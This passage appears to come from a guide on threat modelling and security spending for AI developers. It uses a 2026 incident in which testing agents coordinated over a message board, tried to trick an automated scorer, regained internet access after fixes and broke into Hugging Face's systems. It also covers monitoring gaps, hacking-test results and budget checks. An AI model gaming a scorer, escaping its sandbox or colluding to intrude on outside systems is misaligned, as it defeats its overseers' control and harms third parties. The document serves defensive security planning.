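*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR and Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' main goal was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents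 discussed on their message board were among those 198.

An entry on AI insiders should record whether the agents can write to any shared location. It should also list conditions that make misbehaviour more likely, such as broken tasks and very long runs, because the developer can change them.

OpenAI had several chances to discover the false assumption.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
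|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported unusual scanning inside the research network. | On-call staff advised that the test could continue. |
| 5 July | After an outage, investigators found that someone had taken administrator control of the shared service. | OpenAI blocked the known routes, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing on 7 July. |
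| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again, by another route. | None until 19 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity. | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day. |

The repairs in early July closed the routes that OpenAI knew about, but the sandboxes still depended on a shared service that could reach the internet. If a threat model had stated the isolation assumption and named its owner, that owner could have reopened the entry after the observation in late May, more than six weeks before the attack, provided someone had told them about it. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

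OpenAI says it is putting several independent barriers between risky tests and the internet, so that compromising one service is no longer enough to get through. Its own models will attack those barriers continuously, since a few unrelated changes over several days can unintentionally open a gap. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and testing where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. When a severe alert arrives, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a test.

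According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from the break-in, so this is better evidence that it would catch a repeat than something new. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the planned changes or check OpenAI's own report. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

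### Checking where the money went

Before the incident, OpenAI had invested heavily in monitoring its models' reasoning. The monitors covered many of its largest training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the hacking tests involved in the incident. A budget report could truthfully have listed this monitoring as funded and running. To catch such a gap, someone has to compare where each control operates with where the threat is.

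The hypothetical developer can do this by comparing its accounts with its register. Suppose a year after approving the three controls, it finds the following.

| Control | Approved | Spent | State of the control | Yearly saving so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger login | $4 million | $4 million | Working for all staff | $24 million |
| Narrow interface | $10 million | $4 million | Unfinished, because its engineers moved to a product launch | None |
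| Signed software builds | $6 million | $6 million | Working | $9 million |

The developer has spent 70% of the money but has only 54% of the $61 million saving it expected. It also has no new defence against threat B, an insider working for a state, because the interface was the only one of the three that would have reduced that threat. The board would not learn this from a report on total security spending.

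Staff and computing time can matter as much as cash. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company's first response to the break-in. OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August. The company reported "significant cost and delays" without giving a figure. It shifted resources to match its new view of the threat, but only after an attack forced the change.

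### When to reopen an entry

A review date catches slow changes, but some events should reopen an entry at once.

| Event | What to reconsider | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A control fails, even without harm | The assumption behind the control, and every entry that shares it | The warnings at OpenAI in May and June |
| Another developer has an incident | Whether the same thing could happen here | Four versions of Claude breached outside systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* |
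| The developer's own model approaches a danger threshold | The harm from theft, and the model's access as an insider | In August, OpenAI could not rule out that its coming Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking |
| An outside test finds stronger attackers | The adversary's tier and the number of attempts | The AI Security Institute's test in December |
| A trusted party sends a warning | The spending plan, even if the details are secret | The cryptography statement in December |

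Whoever learns of such an event should tell the entry's owner, who then has perhaps five working days to change the entry or write down why it still holds. Without a written reason, readers can't tell whether anyone reviewed an unchanged entry.

The routine review interval should depend on how fast attackers improve. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the capabilities of leading models were doubling every four months, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. At that rate, capabilities would grow eightfold between yearly reviews but about 1.7-fold between quarterly ones. Developers can review entries about buildings or staff vetting less often than entries about hacking.

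Even specialists can underestimate how quickly AI models are improving at cyberattacks. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two models had broken into it by 1 December.

### A $168 intrusion and the attacker tiers

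The network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, which makes it a fair stand-in for parts of an AI developer. It had stronger defences than AISI's earlier simulations, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that no way in was deliberately planted. GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of the research systems in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

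GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). RAND's lowest tier, OC1, describes an amateur with several days and up to $1,000, which would cover five such runs. But the $168 covers only the use of the model, and the model had advantages in the test that an amateur would not normally have.

| Condition of the test | What a real attacker would face | What to record in the entry |
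|---|---|---|
| AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. | Safeguards and monitoring on the public versions | When a comparable model without safeguards is likely to be available |
| Automated protection ran on the computers, but no person or AI responded to attacks. | Possibly a security team that notices and intervenes | How fast staff responded in the last test |
| A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details. | The work of getting inside first | Whether the estimate assumes that the attacker is already inside |

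The network also lacked cloud services and real users, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, cautions that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He adds in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the test is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

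An earlier evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, supports that caution. The model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, its score for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%, but its evasion score rose only from 51% to 52%. If that pattern lasts, developers should trust defences that detect intruders more than defences that are only hard to break.

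The safeguards may not stop other attackers for long. Haigh expects openly available models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, because they trail the leading models by four to six months. Anyone with suitable hardware could run such a model without its maker monitoring their use. Haigh therefore advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

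RAND's staff and budget figures still make sense for bribery, break-ins and hardware tampering, which need people in particular places. For attacks through computers, the figures are no longer a good measure of skill. A developer could keep the tiers but add to each description the strongest AI model the attacker can use without safeguards and any access the attacker already has.

Cheaper attacks also lead to more attempts. Suppose that AI raises the number of attempts behind threat A from five a year to 20, while each still has a 2% chance of success. The yearly probability of theft rises from about 10% to 33%, and the expected yearly loss rises from $40 million to $133 million. With stronger login and the narrow interface both working, the remaining expected loss would be $27 million instead of $8 million. A further control that halves this remaining loss would then be worth up to $13 million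 a year, compared with $4 million before.

### A warning without attack details

In a joint statement in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

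They still published enough to act on. The weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The remedy is to switch to those standards sooner. Both companies are moving their own switch up from several years away to the first half of 2027, and critical systems will finish earlier.

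Outsiders can't check the mathematics, but they can see that both companies are making an expensive change to their own systems, which suggests that the companies believe the warning. The two separate discoveries also suggest that another laboratory could find the same weaknesses, so secrecy will work for only a limited time. The companies use a similar argument to urge everyone else to make the change.

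A warning can leave out the details of an attack when they wouldn't change the defence, but such a warning is less useful for deciding what to defend first. Suppose the invented developer had planned to spend $6 million on new encryption in 2029. Doing the work in 2027 would use up the money for signed software builds, which save $9 million a year. The change is worthwhile only if switching encryption earlier prevents more than $9 million in expected losses, and nobody at the developer knows enough about the weaknesses to calculate that.

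The board could reasonably add $6 million to the budget instead and have the security team start with the links that carry model weights between data centres, because an eavesdropper might record that traffic now and decrypt it later. The register should cite the joint statement as the reason for the change, so that a reader in 2028 can see why the developer spent the money early without estimating the threat.

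### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer may be a board member, an auditor or a new security chief. The signs below can have innocent explanations, so each comes with evidence that would settle whether it does.

| Problem | Sign | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Unread | Nobody outside the security team can name a decision that the document changed. | Three decisions from the past six months that cite an entry, and separate interviews with an engineer and a budget holder |
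| Unread | Nobody has questioned or corrected an entry since the last version. | The history of changes and comments, with names |
| Unread | Incident reports never mention the threat model. | The last three reports, including one near miss |
| Out of date | Review dates move forward but the text stays the same. | Earlier versions of the five entries with the largest losses |
| Out of date | Entries on hacking don't state which AI models an attacker could use. | The model that the team assumed, and its release date |
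| Out of date | The diagram omits an agent or a shared service. | A current list of accounts and network connections, taken from the systems themselves |
| Out of date | An alert ended with "continue" and no entry changed. | The alert, the name of the person who decided, and the reason |
| Disconnected from the budget | Security purchases have no entry number. | The accounts, with each purchase matched to a threat |
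| Disconnected from the budget | A large threat has neither a funded control nor a signed acceptance. | The board paper in which someone accepted the risk |
| Disconnected from the budget | The company counts a control as finished once it has paid for it. | The latest test result, and a list of systems that the control doesn't cover |
| Disconnected from the budget | The ranking of threats changed but the spending did not. | Two successive rankings beside two successive budgets |

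Threat model entries on AI agents need further evidence. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside researchers to be able to investigate incidents thoroughly by running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. A reviewer who gets only a written summary of an agent's actions should say so beside the conclusion.

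The reviewer should choose which entries to sample, because a company that knows in advance which ones it will have to show can tidy only those. If the reviewer has only a day, following one large threat all the way through is better than skimming the whole document. For threat A, the reviewer would ask who last checked the list of service accounts, find the payment for stronger login, and watch someone try a stolen session token on another device.
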